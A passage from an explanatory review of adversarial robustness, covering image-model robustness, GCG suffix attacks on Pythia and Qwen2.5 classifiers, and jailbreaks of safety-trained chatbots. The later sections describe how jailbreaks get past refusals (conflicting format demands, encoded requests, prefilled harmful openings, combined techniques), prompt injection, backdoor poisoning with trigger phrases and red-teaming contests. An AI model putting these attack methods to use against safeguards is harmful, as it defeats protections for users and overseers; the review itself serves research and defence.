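| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on patterned images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |

At opacity 64, both DINOv2-B and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored higher than the human participants, although Zimmerli and colleagues describe the participants as more robust at every opacity. The participants had a clear lead only under the strongest pattern. They scored 93.3% there, so the patterned pictures were still recognisable and the models' errors were real errors.

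The fine-tuned ResNet-50 matched DINOv2-B despite training on about a hundredth as many images. It was fine-tuned for three passes through ImageNet, with the pattern on half of the images, always at opacity 64. The model performed well on stronger patterns, other shapes and rotation, but much less well on new colours. Fine-tuning on altered images made up for the smaller dataset, but only for alterations fairly similar to those in training.

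### Why gains on natural shifts need not carry over

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from tests on natural distribution shifts. Researchers often measure this kind of robustness as *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on a new test set minus the accuracy that ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy typically reach on that set. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the ImageNet test with newly collected photographs, most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP loses only 6.

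Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness advantage. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on them. It did about as well on the distribution-shift tests as its ImageNet accuracy would predict, so learning from captions did not produce the advantage by itself. The amount of data did not seem to produce it either. When earlier researchers trained models on random subsets of the same data, smaller subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's advantage comes almost entirely from the greater variety of its training images.

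*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had reached a similar result with 204 ImageNet models. Training on more varied data was the only remedy that helped with several natural shifts, but some models trained on 100 times the usual amount of data did not benefit. So even for natural shifts, more data helps mainly when the added images are of new kinds.

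CLIP's training data may include near-copies of some test images. Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled those in a public collection, which is part of that training data. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 then fell, which suggests that it had benefited from the near-copies. They could check only a fraction of the training set, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Varied training data can't cover adversarial perturbations the way it covers paintings. A test set of paintings is the same for every model, and a model trained on many paintings will usually do better on it. An attacker chooses a new perturbation for each picture and each model, using weights that don't exist until training is over. That perturbation is almost certainly not in any photograph on the web, and retraining on more photographs only gives the attacker different weights to work from.

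Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that a perturbation's effect depends heavily on which model it was computed for. Perturbations computed for ViT-L/16 lowered the accuracy of a large ResNet trained on the same 300 million images by only 1.8 points, to 84.3%. Perturbations of the same maximum size computed for the ResNet itself lowered its accuracy to 19.5%.

More data could still help indirectly, by leading a network to rely on more robust patterns. This may have happened in the ResNets tested by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, which improved both on ImageNet-R and under attack. But ViT-B/16 improved on ImageNet-R and got worse under attack, so accuracy on ImageNet-R's paintings can't replace a test with an actual attack.

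Adversarial training can also make a model more robust to adversarial inputs but less robust to some natural changes in images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at 4/255. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on ImageNet-R, at 40.3% compared with 35.4%. It was less accurate on ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, at 9.1% compared with 17.9%.

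## Controlled experiments on language models of different sizes

In the image comparisons, models with more training data usually had more parameters too, so it was hard to tell which had helped. The Pythia language models let researchers test the effect of size separately, because the research group EleutherAI trained ten of them, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned these models into text classifiers and attacked them. Larger models were far more robust on some tasks but no more robust on others.

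### Tasks with a fixed right answer

A language model's last layer scores every possible next token. Howe and colleagues replaced this layer in each Pythia model with a small one that scores two possible answers, which left 7.6 million parameters in the smallest model and 11.6 billion in the largest. They then trained each model in the ordinary way for three passes over 20,000 labelled examples. The table shows the six tasks and the lowest clean accuracy they report for the smallest and largest models.

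| Task | Question | Clean accuracy, 7.6 million parameters | Clean accuracy, 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two strings the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
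| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

They also ran four of the tasks (all but PasswordMatch and WordLength) on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Robustness is easier to test with classification than with a chatbot. A spam email is still spam after someone adds a few odd words to the end, so if the model's answer changes, the model is wrong. With a chatbot, what counts as a failure depends on which requests its developer wanted it to refuse, and someone has to judge each response. Very small models also can't write useful answers to most requests, but even the smallest Pythia model can detect spam.

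All the attacks add a short suffix to the text. The main one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is a rough counterpart of PGD for text. Tokens can't change by a small amount, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for suffix tokens, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. It optimises a separate ten-token suffix for each text. The two black-box attacks used for comparison are RandomToken, which repeatedly tries random suffixes, and BEAST, which builds a longer suffix one token at a time.

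The limit on the suffix's length replaces the perturbation radius, though the suffix is visible, unlike most image perturbations. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, the instructions are to ignore anything after the input, so a suffix can't change the right answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

### Results by task

On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, though, the attack succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Success rates can be compared only within a task, because Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch and for only two on the others. They chose the number of steps to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%.

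From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, clean accuracy rose by about 9 points on IMDB and 8 on WordLength, but robustness improved only on IMDB. Higher clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain why robustness improved on one task and not the other. The WordLength result resembles that of ViT-B/16, the image model that became more accurate but no more robust with more pretraining data.

The trend was weaker in Qwen2.5, where larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The effect of size also varies among other families. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the average attack success rate fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa and rose with size in GPT-2, all within a narrow range of about 42% to 47%.

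Some of the irregularity is due to chance. For *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the last 3% of Pythia's pretraining. Robustness varied a lot between them, although the checkpoints had seen almost the same data. Such random factors could outweigh a doubling of model size, and sometimes a tenfold increase. EleutherAI trained each of these Pythia models only once, so the rise on Spam may partly reflect an unlucky run. The drop on IMDB from almost 100% to under 20% is harder to explain that way.

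The attacker's effort has a much more regular effect. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

ρ/(1 − ρ) = c · κᵃ,

where c and a depend on the model and task. With a equal to 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds of success, which would raise a 10% success rate to about 18%. Howe and colleagues measured κ as a fraction of the computation that went into pretraining the same model. On IMDB and Spam, a was generally smaller for larger Pythia models, so extra effort gained the attacker less. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, size hardly mattered.

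Each step of an attack also takes more computation on a larger model, so the model can look more robust when it only takes longer to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes robustness from the computation an attack requires, using attacks on the refusals of Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models required more computation to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily increase by as much.

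*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) found even less benefit from size against a different kind of attack, which alters the vectors inside the model instead of its input tokens. By controlling the vectors for a single token, an attacker could dictate on the order of 100 tokens of output. The amount of output dictated, relative to how much the attacker controlled, stayed about the same across model sizes. Fort takes this as support for the view that models are vulnerable because their inputs have far more dimensions than their outputs. However, an attacker who can only type text can't set these vectors freely.

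### Learning from attacked examples

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they used GCG to attack the current model on 200 training texts and added the attacked texts to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, some unaltered and some from the pool. They increased the attack from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 at the end.

After five rounds of adversarial training, which used only 1,000 attacked texts, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training for images often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

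Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness but more computation in total. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified this in a preregistered reanalysis of the public data for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale measured how much adversarial training was needed to reduce the attack success rate on Spam to 10%. For a model with N parameters, the computation needed grew as N^0.60 and the number of training examples fell as N^−0.42. A model ten times as large therefore needed about 40% as many examples and four times as much computation.

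Pretraining computation grows in proportion to N for these models, so the computation used for adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of it for the smallest model that Canale analysed to 0.03% for the largest. Howe and colleagues call larger models less compute-efficient and Canale says that scale helps because they judge the same trend by different measures.

Large models may have needed fewer examples partly because of the training schedule. To spend similar amounts of computation on every model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. The attack reached full strength only at the end of each schedule, so small models spent many rounds on weak attacks that large models skipped. Canale thinks this plausibly inflated how much training the small models needed. The four smallest models shared a schedule, and among them the exponent for computation was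 0.25 instead of 0.60, but its 95% interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to settle the question. Large models also often started out more robust, and Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training preserved this lead but didn't extend it.

Although training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, the weaker attack, the robustness they learned was fairly narrow. When the attacker inserted the ten tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The 2024 account suggests that larger models may learn something like "ignore the last ten tokens if they look suspicious", which would fit these results.

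It is less clear whether size helps a model generalise from a weak attack to a strong one. In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that training on random suffixes protected only the larger models against GCG. In experiments from 2025, the smaller models benefited more, and the attack's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. The later experiments used a much longer GCG attack, which may explain the reversal. Canale found that after this kind of training, the longer attack still succeeded more than 10% of the time against every model, regardless of size.

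### When attacker and defender both spend more

Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts after a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph of attack computation against training computation, with logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the computation used for training doubles the computation the attacker needs for each text. All the slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much, so if both sides doubled their computation, attacks would succeed more often. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

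The whole curve lay higher for larger models, so the same amount of compute spent on defence forced the attacker to use more. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that attackers don't find a more efficient method than GCG. On the other hand, the comparison sets the compute for all of adversarial training against the compute for attacking a single text. A defender does the training once, while an attacker who wants to get thousands of spam emails past a filter may have to run the attack separately for each one.

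### Three kinds of data, of which one varied

The models in these experiments learned from pretraining text, labelled examples of the task and attacked examples, and Howe and colleagues varied only the attacked examples. Every Pythia model had the same 300 billion tokens of pretraining and the same number of labelled examples, so the differences between sizes show the effect of adding parameters while ordinary data stay constant. The experiments don't test the plain-data version of the data-scarcity account, which is that more ordinary data would help.

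The results rule out one simple form of that claim, in which the amount of ordinary data alone determines robustness. If it did, all the Pythia models would have been about equally robust on IMDB. Instead, the larger ones were more robust, which is closer to what Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness suggests, since it links smooth fits to larger models. But the law may not apply to these classifiers, and it doesn't explain why extra parameters should help on IMDB and not on WordLength.

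Robust training doesn't always need a huge dataset, at least when it starts from a pretrained model and the attacker can only change ten tokens in a known place. In these experiments, 1,000 attacked texts were enough to protect a classifier on most new texts for several tasks, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 overfitted badly even with 50,000 images. But the training failed to protect against tokens at the beginning, which suggests that protection against a wider range of attacks would take many more examples, or at least more varied ones.

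Qwen2.5's developers report pretraining it on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia. GCG still worked on the Qwen2.5 classifiers, and its success rate kept rising as the attacker used more computation, so that much text did not remove the vulnerability. But a difference in robustness between the two families could not be attributed to the amount of data alone, because Qwen2.5 also has a different design and much of its training text came from larger models instead of people.

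The amount of training data may also vary within the Qwen2.5 family. Alibaba hasn't published the number of tokens for each model size, but Howe and colleagues estimate, based on the previous generation, that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion and the others on 10.5 trillion. If more data does make models robust, the extra data would have helped the smallest model and hidden some of the benefit of model size. Howe and colleagues suspect that the huge training set is one reason why model size mattered less in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, but they didn't test this.

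### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train language models of one size on different amounts of the same kind of text, fine-tune them identically and attack them with optimised suffixes. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several come close in some respects.

*TokSuite* (2025) varied the amount of training text but used milder changes to the input. It trained otherwise similar models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and tested them on inputs altered in ways that affect the splitting. It trained one model in two versions, on about 100 billion and 170 billion tokens. The average loss of performance on altered inputs was 0.22 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so 70% more data did not reduce the loss. However, no attacker optimised these alterations, and a 70% increase is tiny compared with the differences in training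 data between real models.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) covers a wider range of data but a different threat, in which an attacker plants documents in the pretraining set so that a trigger phrase later makes the model misbehave. About 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The additional clean data evidently didn't dilute the planted behaviour, but this result may not carry over to suffix attacks, which exploit weaknesses that nobody planted.

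Other researchers have kept both size and token count fixed and changed the kind of text. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens from one of 25 data collections and then safety-trained in the same way. The choice of collection accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, and random differences between pretraining runs on the same collection for another 32%, though both figures are very uncertain. In 23% of cases, comparing two collections using one model from each reversed the order based on all six models per collection. An experiment on the amount of data would therefore need several pretraining runs at each amount.

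A controlled experiment would also need to check that fine-tuning worked equally well on each model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B performed worse after fine-tuning once its pretraining had passed 2.5 trillion tokens. This shows that more pretraining can harm a fine-tuned model even when no attacker is involved.

Researchers could run a version of the experiment without pretraining new models. EleutherAI released checkpoints from throughout Pythia's pretraining, so researchers could fine-tune and attack the same model after, say, 3, 30 and 300 billion tokens. An early checkpoint isn't quite the same as a finished model trained on less data, because the learning rate was still high when EleutherAI saved it. Still, varying the data a hundredfold at a fixed model size would test the plain-data version much better than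 any comparison between Pythia and Qwen2.5.

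## Jailbreaks of safety-trained language models

Howe and colleagues attacked text classifiers, and a successful attack made a classifier give the wrong answer. A jailbroken chatbot, by contrast, often interprets a harmful request correctly and answers it competently, failing only to follow a rule about which requests to refuse. Models learn that rule in safety training rather than pretraining.

### How jailbreaks differ from perturbed images

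A pretrained model has no refusal rule for an attacker to break. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, without using a jailbreak. The pretrained versions gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, respectively, and the safety-trained versions to 0% and 2.1%.

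Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt point out in *Jailbroken* (2023) that a jailbreak draws out an ability the model already has, whereas an adversarial image causes an error. Much of that ability survives the attack. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to maximum, lost only 7.7%. Many jailbreaks are also long, readable prompts that an attacker can reuse for different harmful requests, while PGD computes a new perturbation for each image.

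Other jailbreaks are much more like adversarial images. GCG, the suffix attack that Howe and colleagues used on classifiers, also works against refusals. Its suffixes are usually gibberish, which no person would take as a reason to grant a harmful request. Jailbreaks can also transfer between models, as image perturbations do, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) links this to similarities in how the models represent their inputs. Optimised suffixes and the perturbed images that made LLaVA comply more often are probably the same phenomenon as adversarial images, but directed at a refusal rule. Long role-play prompts seem to need a different explanation.

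### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for why jailbreaks work. In spring 2023 they tested these on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts based on the developers' safety tests. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the prompts and Claude answered none.

The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. Some jailbreaks add harmless-looking demands about the form of the reply that are hard to meet while refusing. One such attack on GPT-4 worked for 25% of the prompts. It worked for none when Wei and colleagues reversed the demands, so the effect came from the conflict and not just from the extra text.

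They trace the conflict to the training objective. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based, reinforcement learning maximised roughly

reward for the reply − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model) + γ · log-probability of pretraining text.

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β and γ are fixed weights. The second and third terms penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, so safety training always gives up some safety to stay close to that behaviour. Adding data would not remove either term.

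The second explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers many kinds of input that safety training doesn't. GPT-4 learned during pretraining to read a common computer encoding of text, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests written that way. It answered 34% of the harmful prompts when they were encoded this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mainly because it couldn't decode them, and 91% of its replies were too confused or off-topic to count as answers or refusals.

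More pretraining can therefore make a model easier to jailbreak if safety training doesn't expand with it. Each language, file format or cipher that a model learns is another form in which it can follow a harmful request, and the safety examples need to cover that form too. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a less capable filter can't flag a request that only the model can decode.

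Wei and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models may also differ in safety training, and the researchers could only infer what the pretraining and safety-training data contained. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also wasn't safer overall. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of the prompts against it and 75% against GPT-4, and for every prompt at least one method worked against each of the three models tested. Chang and colleagues kept safety training the same, but they varied the kind of pretraining text, not the amount.

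Attackers can also combine techniques. The strongest combination worked on 94% of the prompts against GPT-4, though most of its component techniques worked on between a fifth and a half when used alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that combinations still get past defences that stop each technique separately. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, has catalogued 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which allow more than 100 million valid combinations (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Safety training can include only a tiny sample of these, so the model has to generalise to the rest. Safety-trained models may well lack varied safety examples, which more web text wouldn't supply.

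### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training can also leave gaps in the replies it covers. Qi and colleagues found that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. For each position k in a harmful answer y to a request x, they measured

KL(safety-trained model(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ pretrained model(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)),

which is how differently the two models predict the next token after the same request and the same beginning of an answer. In both Llama and Gemma, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

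Once a safety-trained model is partway into a harmful answer, it continues much as the pretrained model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50% as the beginning got longer. They also made the pretrained models start every reply with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase reduced harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. These models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could do well in tests by teaching only how to begin one.

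Ordinary safety data teach a model little beyond opening with a refusal. The example refusals that people write don't normally begin by complying and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model gets almost no feedback on how to continue a reply that has started harmfully. Adding more examples of the same kind would not fix this.

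Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training further into the reply and often made the model more robust to several common attacks. The added examples helped because they were a new kind of training data, much as varied images helped CLIP handle natural distribution shifts.

Models seem to have more information about harmfulness than they use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless text more clearly as a response gets longer, especially if the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described shallow refusal as a known property of current models. It proposes training a model to assess the request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect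 of training over more tokens. Outsiders cannot easily check how shallow the refusals of the leading commercial models are, because the KL measurement requires both the pretrained and the safety-trained version.

### Size, capability and release date

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to get chat models to say harmful things. The study compared four types of model at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Plain language models were about equally easy to attack at every size, and so were models prompted to be harmless. A third type, which generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful ones, was the hardest to attack at every size, though often because it was evasive. Larger models of this type were no harder to attack than smaller ones.

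Only among the models trained with reinforcement learning were larger versions harder to attack. Their rewards came from a preference model trained on thousands of attacks on an earlier chatbot, so even this early benefit of size appeared in models that had learned from attack data.

Later studies disagree about whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as attackers and found a strong correlation between a target's capability and its resistance, though more capable attackers also succeeded more often. The paper forecasts that a human attacker of fixed skill will succeed less often as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a much weaker correlation in a public contest with human attackers, where a model's score on a science benchmark accounted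 for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that attacks using gradients or raw scores worked better on larger models, though this was less clear for GPT models.

The choice of attacker may explain part of the disagreement. An attacking model of fixed ability falls behind as its targets improve, while people can invent new attacks. Developers with more capable models may also spend more on safety, which would produce a correlation between capability and robustness even if capability had no effect.

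*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes AISI's search for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. For one model, the search took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's size, capability and pretraining data were the same in both cases, so they can't by themselves explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes it to the developer's investment in defending against biological misuse. AISI adds that categories with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking them interferes less with ordinary users.

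Differences between developers are just as large in 2026. In July, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. By this measure, 63 combinations were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 500 combinations put together by experts, 385 were universal against Grok, 231 against Gemini, and none against the other two.

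A newer release isn't always more robust. The experts' combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked on it unchanged.

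The newest models from the leading developers fail much less often. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 2.9% chance of obtaining help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% from the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once against Astra. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report a wide gap between open and closed models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

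### What training on attacks has achieved

Developers of the leading assistants go well beyond ordinary safety training. They collect or generate attacks and train the models to resist them, and many also add classifiers that block harmful requests and replies. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on generated examples, some rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise lists blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside training. How well these assistants resist attacks is therefore evidence of what adversarial data can do, but it can't show how robust a model would be without such data.

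In 2023, training against particular attacks gave narrow protection. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. The model even refused a harmless role-play request. But for each of the 32 harmful prompts they tested, some other kind of jailbreak worked.

An attacker that keeps adapting provides more varied training data. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) trained attackers and defenders together, using five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attackers found attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those found against a fixed defender, and the defenders became more robust than models trained on a fixed set of attacks.

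OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that learned at the same time, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The attacks were prompt injections, malicious instructions placed in material such as a web page or an email that a model handles for a user. They test whether the model ignores a third party's instructions, not whether it refuses its own user. One class of injection worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports no loss of normal capabilities.

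This improvement fits the robust-training version of the data-scarcity account, if each new model learned from more attacks than the last. But OpenAI hasn't said how many attacks it used, and successive models differ in other ways. The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

Extra layers of defence have made jailbreaks slower to find. When AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second. AISI credits newer safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes, so the gain can't be attributed to attack data alone. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

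### Adaptive attackers

Testing a model on a fixed list of jailbreaks can make it seem more robust than it is, as weak attacks did for many published image defences. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models' robustness from 0 to 100 on known jailbreaks and on PAIR, an attack in which another language model revises the prompt after each of the target model's replies.

| Model | Known jailbreaks | Adaptive attack |
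|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.1 | 41.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| Grok 3 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5 look equally robust to the known jailbreaks, but their scores differ by 55 points under the adaptive attack. Later models from the same developer did much better against it. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, came first, and a version with 122 billion parameters scored 98. However, anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its refusals, so a high score means much less protection for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

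Some attacks are much stronger than PAIR. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues found that it evaded deployed classifiers almost perfectly and barely reduced the models' abilities. Timm and colleagues left out this method and all others that adapt to a target's responses. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore withstood new combinations of known techniques, which is still an achievement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model by randomly combining techniques would cost more than $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5.

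Public contests bring in attackers who can adapt. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). In a contest that ran from November 16 to 27, Gray Swan counted 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At a rate of 0.3%, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

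Even these rates may understate what a stronger attacker could do. In OpenAI's recreation of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Chance also affects whether a jailbreak works. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* generated ten replies to each jailbreak prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, the harmfulness scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

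## Experiments that add adversarial training to large image datasets

Unlike the chatbot results, experiments on image models can separate the effect of adversarial training from that of more data. In one experiment, two networks learned from the same half a million extra photographs, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, and only the adversarially trained network became robust. Other experiments show that adversarial training works better with more images, though the improvement is often smaller than the headline figures.

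### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied the same two Gaussian clouds as Schmidt and colleagues. They proved for this setting that the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled. Their method, self-training, first applies Schmidt and colleagues' averaging rule to the few labelled examples, which produces a classifier that is fairly accurate but not robust. This classifier predicts a label for every unlabelled example, and self-training then applies the averaging rule to those examples with their predicted labels.

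Some guesses are wrong, but if clearly more than half are right and there are enough examples, the average still points towards the true class centre. Self-training needs more inputs than training with true labels, but only by a constant factor, which is 72 in the proofs and probably smaller in practice. Irrelevant examples increase the number needed more sharply. If only a tenth of the unlabelled examples belong to either class, the method needs ten times as many relevant ones, and so a hundred times as many in total. That could matter for web collections, where most pictures are irrelevant to any given task.

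For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick 500,000 suitable pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from. An ordinarily trained network guessed their labels. A new network then trained on all 550,000 images with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises the average of

L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far a perturbation within the radius can shift the model's predicted probabilities, and it doesn't involve the label.

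| Training method | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 50,000 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial | 550,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary | 550,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

Increasing the training set elevenfold, to 550,000 images, raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training by 0.4 points and left its robust accuracy at zero. With adversarial training, the same increase raised robust accuracy by 7 points. This is evidence that more data improves robustness when combined with adversarial training but not on its own, although 550,000 images are far fewer than the 400 million used to train CLIP.

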